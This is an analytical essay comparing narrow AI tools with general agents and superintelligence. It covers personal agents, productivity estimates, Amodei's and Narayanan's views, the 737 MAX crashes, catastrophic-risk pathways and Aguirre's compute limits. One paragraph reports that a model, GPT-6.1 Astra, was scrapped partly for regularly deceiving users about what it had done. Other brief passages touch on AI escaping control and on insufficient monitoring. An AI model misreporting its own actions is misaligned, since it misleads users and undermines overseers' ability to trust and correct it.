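Programming tools were the first to turn into agents. GitHub's Copilot began by suggesting code for a person to accept or reject. OpenAI launched its coding agent, Codex, in May 2025, and such agents can do hours of work independently. In *AI productivity tools are overhyped and overfunded. Investors should look elsewhere*, Malhi (2026) estimates that coding accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of the $150 to $200 billion a year that AI applications earn, and describes newer products that work on a large program for weeks. He argues that tools people have to supervise "simply cannot compete" with software that does months of work in a couple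 of days, and he expects the same change in law, medicine and most other fields.

Malhi is a partner at Northzone, an investment firm that owns stakes in such products, so he has a reason to promote them. Programming is also an unusually favourable case, because a computer can test the result and a programmer can undo a bad change. Malhi concedes that the simpler tools "all deliver as advertised", but he complains that there are far too many of them and that the twenty-fifth program for taking notes in meetings will struggle to survive as a business. Its failure would hurt its investors, but people who want notes would still have other programs to use.

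Personal agents reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published on 8 September, presented a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Fewer people used it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures from some weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. That is quick growth for a new product, but Muse's audience is still tiny compared with the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps every day.

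*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, in late September for customers who paid $100 a month, and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. The journalist Casey Newton's Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule. It also helped to complete an insurance form by finding his lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A narrow tool could do any one of those steps, but the value lay in connecting them, which gives developers an incentive to make tools both broader and more independent.

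The companies expect to make money from agents. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks Muse will earn more per user than the company's existing apps. Meta reportedly plans to take a cut of the transactions Muse makes, which would give it a direct incentive to build an agent that buys things rather than one that only recommends them.

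So far, there is clearer evidence of demand for agents than of profit. Grok Bot, a rival agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX, had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, but Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with revenue, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*. OpenAI had limited Dots to its most expensive plan partly because they use so much computing power. It opened them to more people after making its models more efficient and sending easier tasks to cheaper ones. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks, Forlini reports. Simple tools avoid these computing costs, so they still have an advantage in routine jobs.

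These agents also ask for approval before taking some actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) explains that purchases through Wallet, ChatGPT's payment feature, also need the user's approval. The products on sale can therefore watch, search and draft freely, but are expected to wait for approval before spending money. Karnofsky predicted this arrangement, and also predicted that people would relax the checks as they came to trust the system.

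Unreliability can also hold agents back. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Such deception is much worse in an agent that works out of sight with access to someone's email and bank account than in a chatbot, whose answers the user can at least read.

Repetto's second bet looks poor after this autumn, when millions of people were willing to try an open-ended assistant. Drexler's narrower claim looks stronger. Dots and Muse are general agents, but they carry out tasks for customers, and nobody is paying for an assistant that redesigns itself.

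### Which fields favour agents?

Aviation, by contrast, has kept its automation narrow. An airline gains nothing from an autopilot that can also answer email, and it couldn't use one until a regulator had approved it. The first machine-learning systems in line for European approval only warn the pilot. Autoland acts on its own, but only to land the plane in an emergency. Buyers are paying partly for that narrowness, because it made certification possible.

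A rough calculation explains much of the difference. Removing a human check saves money when

cost of the check > extra errors without it × loss from each error

Suppose that checking an assistant's emails costs $2 of somebody's time per email and prevents a $50 error in one email out of 100. The check saves an average of 50 cents per email, which is less than it costs, so people will stop doing it. Now suppose that a pharmacist's check of a prescription costs $20 and prevents a $100,000 error in one case out of 1,000. That check saves an average of $100, so it is well worth keeping. If the software improved until the check caught an error in only one prescription out of 10,000, the average saving would fall to $10 and the pharmacist would look too expensive.

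| Feature of the field | Favours tools | Favours agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Deaths, or losses nobody can reverse | Cheap or easy to undo |
| Checking | Quick for a person | Slow for a person, or automatic |
| The job | One step at a time | Many linked steps across different systems |
| Responsibility | A regulator or licensed professional answers for the result | The user accepts the risk |

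When there is no time to ask a person, software has to act by itself even if a mistake would be terrible, as stability control does in a skid. Engineers then usually make it safe by limiting what it can do. Tasks that are both dangerous and urgent therefore tend to be given to narrow systems, and general agents do best where the work is varied and a mistake is survivable.

Two features in the table will change as AI improves. Errors will become rarer and software will do more of the checking, so fields that now keep a person in charge will have less financial reason to do so. The worst possible loss will not shrink in the same way, but a company may ignore it if someone else would bear it. The pharmacist's job would then depend on whether the law still required a signature. This pressure is much weaker for an autopilot, because even a perfect one has no other tasks to do.

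## How much of what people want from AI could narrow systems deliver?

If customers prefer general agents, a society that stopped at narrow tools would give something up, and how much would depend on which kinds of AI it did without. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so forgoing one would lose only potential benefits. Forgoing general-purpose models as well would be a much bigger sacrifice, because people already use them in offices, hospitals and laboratories. People who argue that AGI is unnecessary do not always say whether they would forgo these models too.

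### Von Wendt's case for specialised tools

The German writer Karl von Wendt makes the most direct case for narrow AI in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay he wrote after signing the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He rejects the idea that AI can only develop from narrow systems to AGI and then superintelligence, which would force people to choose between a dangerous future and a disappointing one.

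Von Wendt points out that ordinary technologies are specialised. A car can't fly, and a helicopter is no use for a trip to the supermarket. Even electricity, which looks like a general technology, needs many specialised machines to generate, distribute and use it. Specialised inventions have produced a world that would seem magical to someone from the 17th century, and he sees no sign that their value is nearly exhausted. He expects narrow AI to bring self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases, and he thinks AlphaFold is worth more to humanity than large language models. He also thinks that many narrow systems working with each other and with people could do "almost anything", including inventing new technologies.

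Von Wendt accepts that a superintelligence with the right goals would outperform any collection of narrow systems, and that building those systems separately might cost more. But he expects AGI to escape human control above a certain level of intelligence, so he compares narrow AI only with AGI below that level, and believes the narrow systems would be worth more. His curves are hypothetical and have no numbers, so the conclusion depends on how intelligent AGI can become before people lose control of it. General-purpose models have become far more useful since 2023 while remaining largely under their developers' control, so narrow systems now have to be more useful for his conclusion to hold.

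The comparison with cars and electricity also leaves out the engineers, who used general intelligence to decide what to invent, notice which machines would work well together and repair what failed. Narrow AI still relies on people in this way. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet employs 55 per cent more radiologists than before, according to Prospect. Each model detects particular findings, and somebody has to decide what all the findings mean for the patient. Von Wendt's proposal therefore combines narrow AI with human general intelligence, and the supply of skilled people limits how much that combination can do.

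The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on the essay, agreed that narrow AI could deliver almost every specific benefit people imagine getting from AGI, from longer lives to better ways of limiting climate change. He compared AGI to stem cells, which can develop into many other kinds of cell but are especially likely to turn cancerous. Most cells in an embryo commit early to a single role, such as neuron or red blood cell, which makes them more useful and less likely to kill the body. Miller estimated that an adult has more than 30 trillion cells, of which only about 200,000 are stem cells.

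Miller warned against using that ratio to decide how many AGIs the world can safely have. Animals evolved ways to manage the cancer risk over hundreds of millions of generations, and he would keep the number of AGIs close to zero until people understand them much better. The figure of 200,000 also seems to cover only the stem cells that make blood, since the gut and the skin have their own.

The analogy has a bigger problem as an argument for building only narrow systems. Every specialised cell descends from an unspecialised one, and a person who lost all their blood stem cells would die once their existing blood cells wore out. Many narrow AI systems, such as MedGemma, likewise derive from general models. Brain cells are also specialised, and none of them can think, but together they produce general intelligence, so a system built from narrow parts is not necessarily narrow.

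### Large effects without superintelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, have a different reason to think people can do without superintelligence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

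Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from making products with them, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use those products. Electricity shows why the last stage takes so long. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came after about 40 years, when factories had rearranged their machines around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers, as Narayanan explains in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

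A simple calculation shows what this means for AI:

gain in productivity ≈ share of working hours spent using AI × share of time saved in those hours

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The estimated productivity gain was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At the upper estimate, a perfect AI that did this work instantly would save only 3.5 per cent of all working time. If people had instead used the tools of 2024 for 35 per cent of working hours, they would have saved about 8.75 per cent. Adoption and intelligence are not fully independent, because people use better AI for more of their work, but the example shows how wider adoption can matter more than greater intelligence.

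In September 2025 the pair restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that this would remain true even if AI could improve itself. Their forecast of slow change therefore doesn't require AI progress to stall, and they found it strange that the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new supporters. As evidence of slow adoption, they noted that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried one on any given day. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

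Narayanan made this condition more prominent in a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He now thought companies might achieve a form of self-improvement in the laboratory, but denied that it would automatically produce superintelligence or put everyone out of work. He also argued that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never got better, as people made them more reliable, connected them to other software and changed the rules on their use.

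None of this is an argument for narrow AI, because the existing models Narayanan has in mind include general-purpose ones, and much of their economic value comes from breadth. If he is right, a society could give up superintelligence and lose little for decades, but it might lose a great deal by giving up chatbots and coding agents.

One of Narayanan's findings favours narrow systems for certain jobs. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent gives the same result each time, handles small changes and detects its own failures. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks is useful for those tasks, but one that fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time on any task is hard to use at all. Narayanan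 concluded that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without supervision. An autopilot is not general-purpose, and a chatbot that advises a doctor works under the doctor's supervision.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI self-improvement, argues that AI's generality makes it spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group replies that the sepsis program is the wrong example. A hospital has to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the software to its records and train its staff before anyone can use such a tool, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot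 and ask whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The two surveys seem to have asked about different uses, and neither figure shows how often AI changed what happened to a patient. But the group's comparison of the two kinds of software is convincing. Narrow tools can require a separate purchase and separate training for each task, so a society that relied on them alone would probably get AI's benefits more slowly.

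The group disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about self-improvement. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then to overcome obstacles that they treat as fixed. For example, self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because practising on real roads is dangerous. The group replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns. This is a good answer where the obstacle is a lack of practice, but a weaker one where people have to rewrite a law or wait ten years to see a drug's effects.

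*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, grants that adoption may be slow in safety-critical fields but argues that AI could still change society in ways no earlier technology did. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the change requires superintelligence.

### What a "virtual biologist" could add

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best-known case that the largest benefits need general AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops general-purpose models, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but he also trained as a biologist. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in five to ten years.

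Amodei describes a virtual biologist that does everything human biologists do, including choosing the question, designing the experiment, directing laboratory robots or human assistants, and inventing new ways to measure things. He thinks people misunderstand how AI would help biology when they picture software that analyses data and object that it can't produce better data. A collection of narrow tools would leave most of a biologist's work to people.

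His argument depends on his estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks the rate could be at least ten times higher if there were many more talented researchers. As evidence, he notes that a small number of people make a surprising share of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

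The CRISPR example is well chosen, because someone had to notice that a fact about bacteria could solve a problem in genetics, and no narrow system would have had the task of finding that connection. But one example does not establish the tenfold estimate, and Amodei calls his numbers guesses. He also describes AlphaFold as a proof of principle, though it is "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Its success shows that AI can beat decades of careful human work on a problem that people have already defined, but it does not show whether AI can choose the next problem equally well.

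Amodei rejects the singularity as well. He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, because cells take time to grow and experiments have to be done in sequence. He thinks the idea that superior intelligence would solve everything within days ignores these limits. His essay therefore supports the need for general AI, but not for an intelligence explosion.

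Clinical trials are the hardest of these limits to avoid. Narayanan points out that they often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and that no amount of computing in a laboratory can replace them. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A standard rule of thumb for planning a trial supports him:

patients needed in each group ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ (delta) is the average benefit of the drug, and σ (sigma) measures how much patients' results vary for other reasons. The trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group if the benefit is a tenth of the variation, but only 64 if it is half. A general AI that found much better drugs could therefore use far fewer people to test whether they work.

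Safety testing is harder to speed up. To be 95 per cent confident that a serious side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case, however well the drug works. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which regulators approved within nine months, as an example of speed, but the main trials of those vaccines each had at least 30,000 volunteers. If a side effect takes ten years to appear, researchers will still have to wait that long to observe it, unless AI also finds a reliable way to predict it.

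### Four results

AlphaFold 2 is the strongest evidence that narrow AI can be useful in science. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Determining that shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone within about one ångström of its measured position, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method was off by nearly three. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

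Weather forecasting offers a more immediate benefit. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, as AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. An extra day gives people more time to leave and hospitals more time to move patients. Through 6 September of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days, according to Michael Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

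General models have had their clearest successes in mathematics and software. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has few immediate practical uses, but mathematicians can now rely on the many theorems that assumed the hypothesis was true.

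The software result is more useful day to day. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4, though that proof was broader, covering everything the kernel was supposed to do. Still, many software projects now have the resources for a modest proof, which few had before.

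| Result | Type of AI | What it learned from or checked against | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Narrow | About 170,000 measured structures | Decide which proteins matter and what to do about them |
| Hurricane model | Narrow | Weather and storm records | Issue warnings and organise evacuations |
| Riemann hypothesis | General | Existing mathematics; strict rules of proof | Understand the proof and build on it |
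| 123 software libraries | General | Existing code; a program that checks proofs | Decide which properties are worth proving |

The two types of AI worked on different problems, so these results don't show that either is better at science. The narrow systems had decades of measurements to learn from. The general models worked on mathematics and code, where they could draw on a huge amount of written material and any expert or suitable program can check the answer. A narrow system might also have done well on those problems. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which only writes formal proofs, and a companion program for geometry together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are far easier than the Riemann hypothesis, but that result also came two years earlier.

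The proof of the Riemann hypothesis bears on what general AI can discover. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that people associate with great scientific discoveries, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas such as some mathematical problems. After the proof in November, the exception for mathematics looks much larger. But his broader point was about tasks whose results nobody can verify quickly, and the proof doesn't test that. A bold idea about the cause of a disease may take years of experiments to confirm, so an AI gets far less practice at coming up with good ones.

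In all four cases, researchers also knew what would count as a correct protein shape, storm track or proof. Amodei's forecast depends on discoveries of new techniques like gene editing, and none of the four results is a discovery of that kind.

### Which benefits need breadth?

Three features of a task largely determine whether a narrow system can do it. Developers must be able to specify the task in advance, or they cannot train and test a system for it. They need good data, or at least an automatic check that lets the system learn from its own attempts. And the work should stay within one field, since a system can't use a fact from a subject it doesn't cover.

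| What people want | Specified in advance? | Good data or automatic check? | Crosses fields? | Would narrow AI be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, automatic landing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Storm tracks, protein shapes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safer driving | Mostly | Yes | A little | Largely, with some human help |
| Security proofs for software | Yes, once someone states the property | Yes | Somewhat | Perhaps |
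| Proofs of famous conjectures | Yes | Yes | Often, between branches of mathematics | Unclear |
| Help with everyday paperwork | No | Mixed | Yes | Only for routine forms |
| A treatment for Parkinson's disease | Only parts of it | Patchy | Yes | For some steps |
| A new technique like gene editing | No | No | Yes | Probably not |

The top rows include some very large benefits. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and Waymo's record suggests that largely narrow software could prevent many of those deaths. Better forecasts and faster scans would help people even if AI never made a scientific discovery of its own.

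A precise goal doesn't by itself make a task suitable for a narrow system. For example, the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, but a proof might draw on almost any branch of mathematics. Whether a system that only did mathematics would count as narrow depends partly on the definition.

Narrow systems can help with some parts of the work on Parkinson's disease but are less suited to others. In most patients, clumps of a protein called alpha-synuclein build up in brain cells. Narrow systems can search for molecules that stick to a chosen target, read brain scans and measure a patient's tremor from a wristwatch. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is of limited help with alpha-synuclein because the protein has no single stable shape on its own. Deciding what to target is a larger difficulty. Researchers have to weigh evidence from genetics, cell biology, the gut, the immune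 system and patients' histories, and nobody can write that task down as a set of inputs with correct outputs.

People disagree about who should do that weighing. In the comments on *Too soon*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that without general AI, researchers wouldn't know which questions to ask or which specialised systems to build. Another replied that an AGI no cleverer than a human would, by definition, be no better at finding the right questions. But a company could run thousands of copies of one human-level system, which could provide the many extra talented researchers that Amodei's tenfold estimate requires. Human scientists with good narrow tools might reach the same treatment, but probably later.

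The benefits of general AI might also outlast its use. Once Claude proves something about a software library, the proof stays valid for that version even if nobody runs Claude again. A general model could similarly help design a drug or write code for a better autopilot. A society that stopped using general models would keep these products but would have to find the next ones by other means.

### What waiting would cost

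*Too soon* gives a personal account of that delay. Its writer, who has thought about the dangers of AI for 25 years, lost a mother to bacterial meningitis and expects that within two decades medicine will extend healthy lives faster than people age. Before her death, the writer found it easy to say that AI developers should go slowly, but now accepts that this would sacrifice millions of lives, while going faster might end all of them. In the comments, a researcher who studies ageing put the chance of anyone now alive reaching 200 without AGI at about zero, but thought people might manage it without strong superintelligence. Another commenter, whose father has Parkinson's disease, would not risk everyone's life even to save him.

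The cost of delay depends on how much narrow AI could do in the meantime:

lives lost to delay = deaths per year × share that general AI would prevent × (1 − share of those that narrow AI would prevent anyway) × years of delay

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that general AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, and that narrow tools would prevent half of that third anyway. Delaying general AI by a year would then result in 10 million more deaths. The figure would be 20 million if narrow tools prevented none of that third, and 2 million if they prevented nine tenths of it. Arguments about the harm from delay often leave out narrow tools and compare general AI with no AI at all.

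Ten million lives is an enormous loss, about one in 800 of the people now alive. On these figures, arriving a year earlier would on average lose more lives than it saved if hurrying raised the chance of human extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. Anyone who also counts future generations, as *Too soon* does, would accept even less risk. Someone who thinks AI poses no such danger, or that narrow systems would be just as dangerous, would see little reason to wait.

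## Would a world with only narrow AI be safe, and could it be kept that way?

Waiting for general AI makes sense only if the narrow systems people use in the meantime are much safer. An autopilot will not scheme against its owners, but it can kill people even when it works exactly as its designers specified.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Before both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and set further forward, so they tended to lift the nose further when the plane was already at a steep angle. MCAS, which did not learn from data, had the single job of countering this by moving the tailplane whenever a sensor indicated that the plane's angle to the oncoming air was too steep.

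Boeing had specified that MCAS rely on one such sensor, although the aircraft carried two. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later, for as long as the sensor kept reporting a steep angle. Most pilots did not know the software existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. On the first flight, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, and the crew counteracted the software more than 20 times before they lost control.

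Reliability figures for components do not catch this kind of fault, because they count how often a part departs from its specification. Here the specification itself was dangerous. The relevant calculation is

crashes per hour = rate of false sensor readings × chance that the crew does not recover

Suppose the sensor gives a badly false reading once in 100,000 hours, and one crew in ten fails to recover. The result would be one crash per million hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, even if the software always follows its instructions. A second computer with the same instructions would give the same command.

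Boeing considered unwanted activation in its safety analysis but assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. It therefore classed the failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, so the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply. American accident investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tailplane but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. The real crews had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting warnings about speed and height at the same time.

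After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came four months later. Regulators then grounded the MAX, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. The revised software compares readings from both sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots.

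The software's narrowness helped after the crashes, because investigators could trace the fault to a few design decisions and engineers could correct it in every aircraft. But narrowness had not prevented the crashes, and every step of the repair depended on people being willing to act.

### Which harms could become catastrophic?

A faulty airliner can kill hundreds of people before somebody grounds it. To kill a million, a narrow system would have to operate in a great many places or set off something that spreads by itself.

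Specialised models in biology are the most worrying example of the second kind. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink thinks chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, because they can guide someone with little training, while biological design tools could increase the harm that a skilled group could do. A world without general-purpose models would therefore have fewer potential attackers, but the most capable ones would still have biological design tools.

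The same program can often be used for good or harm. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company described reversing the scoring of software that designs medicines, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, it had proposed about 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and turning a design into a weapon takes materials, skill and time. Chemical weapons also stay roughly where people release them, unlike a contagious disease.

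Weapons that pick their own targets need only narrow skills, such as recognising a vehicle and steering towards it. The damage they could do depends mostly on how many an army or a militia can buy, but a single mistake by software that warns of nuclear attack could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a false alarm and reported it as one. The system was much simpler than a modern speech recogniser, but it was dangerous because Soviet leaders could have launched nuclear missiles in response to its warnings.

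A single fault can also affect many organisations at once if they use the same product. If 1,000 hospitals each run different software, and each program fails on one day in 1,000, then about one hospital has a problem on a typical day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all the hospitals use the same software and share the same fault, the average number of failures is the same, but every hospital fails on the same day, about once every three years. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

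| Harm | What limits it | Could it kill a million people? |
|---|---|---|
| A bad specification in one product | People notice the accidents and stop using it | Very unlikely |
| One fault in many copies | Backups, manual operation and the speed of repairs | Only if it cut off essentials such as power or water for a long time |
| Weapons that choose targets | How many weapons each side has | Yes, in a large war |
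| Misuse of a biology model | Laboratory skill, materials and public health defences | Yes, if the result was a contagious disease |
| False warning of a nuclear attack | A person who checks before anyone launches | Yes |

A world without a singularity would therefore not necessarily be safe, but it would avoid one serious danger that people fear from superintelligence, which is that it could defeat their attempts to turn it off. In every row of the table, people have to misuse the narrow system, connect it to something dangerous or neglect to turn it off. Without superintelligence, existing safeguards such as aircraft certification and public health would at least be dealing with familiar kinds of problems.

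### Aguirre's three properties

A world with only narrow AI is no longer possible, because people all over the world have downloaded general-purpose models such as Gemma 3, and no government could find and delete every copy. Anyone who wants to limit AI now has to decide which general systems to allow.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed one answer in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He scores AI on autonomy (how much it does without human direction), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks uncontrollable AI would score high on all three. In the ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, he says that systems with only one of these properties are the least problematic, while those with two are more useful but riskier and need major efforts to manage.

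Aguirre gives AlphaGo as an example of a capable but narrow system. Other systems would fit his scheme roughly as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Low | Low | High at transcription |
| Autopilot | High | Low | Modest |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Personal agent that books and buys | High | High | Moderate to high |
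| Program that only does AI research | High | Low | High |

The language learner and the autopilot each have one strong property. Under Aguirre's rules, their developers would have no special obligations before training, though a regulator could require evidence of safety before a risky use, as aviation regulators already do. Developers of a system with two strong properties would have to register it before training and pass outside audits before releasing it. A system with all three would need advance approval and something close to a guarantee of safety.

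Keep The Future Human defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of a harmful event and a reason to believe that number. Aguirre takes this idea from fields such as aviation and hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually supply the reason. But MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, followed its specification, so a proof that it did so would not have prevented the crashes.

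The last row of the table, a program that does nothing but AI research, is a bigger problem. It could start recursive self-improvement, yet a company could build it legally after registration and an audit because it would have only two strong properties. Aguirre's limits on computation might stop its successors from growing too large, but it would not stand out as the system to worry about most if judged by his three properties alone.

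He acknowledges that the properties are hard to separate. Pushing one very far tends to raise the others, and he thinks it would be difficult to build a highly general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. The same problem affects narrow systems such as driverless cars, because driving is nominally one task but doing it very reliably takes wide knowledge of the world.

### Limits on computation

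Autonomy and generality are difficult to measure, so Aguirre also proposes limits on computation, which are easier to check. He would ban training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until countries agree to raise the limits. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the training limit. If spending and hardware grew as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the largest training runs would have reached that limit about three years after GPT-4. A government that adopted it today might therefore be requiring companies to train models with less computation than they already use.

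Narrow systems could be trained with far less computation than the limit allows. One training pass over the 4.3 million hours of speech used for Omnilingual ASR takes about 3 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb, or roughly 1/30,000 of the limit. AlphaFold used about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4, according to Keep The Future Human. An autopilot with hand-written control laws needs no training.

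Better algorithms make a fixed limit weaker every year:

effective computation allowed after t years = 10²⁷ × gᵗ

Here g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. If g is 3, then after four years developers could do as much with 10²⁷ operations as they could originally have done with 81 times as many. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to divide the limit by three each year. After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, less than GPT-4 used. Narrow systems would still be well below the limit, but inspectors would have a much harder job, because they would have to watch any organisation that could afford a model of GPT-4's size instead of only a few companies with enormous data centres.

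A limit on computation therefore provides time, which Aguirre expects companies to use to make smaller systems better and more specialised. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth if developers kept refining them.

### From a ban to a speed limit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do it safely, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement did not oppose narrow AI. Its opening said that AI tools might bring great health and prosperity, and distinguished them from AI companies' goal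 of building systems that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive work.

The statement was a few sentences long, with no definition of where superintelligence begins and no mention of who would enforce a ban. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI, objected that nobody could turn such a statement into policy. He also asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe unless somebody built it, and feared that governments would give one institution a monopoly on building it.

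A year later, some leaders of AI companies were themselves asking for limits. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

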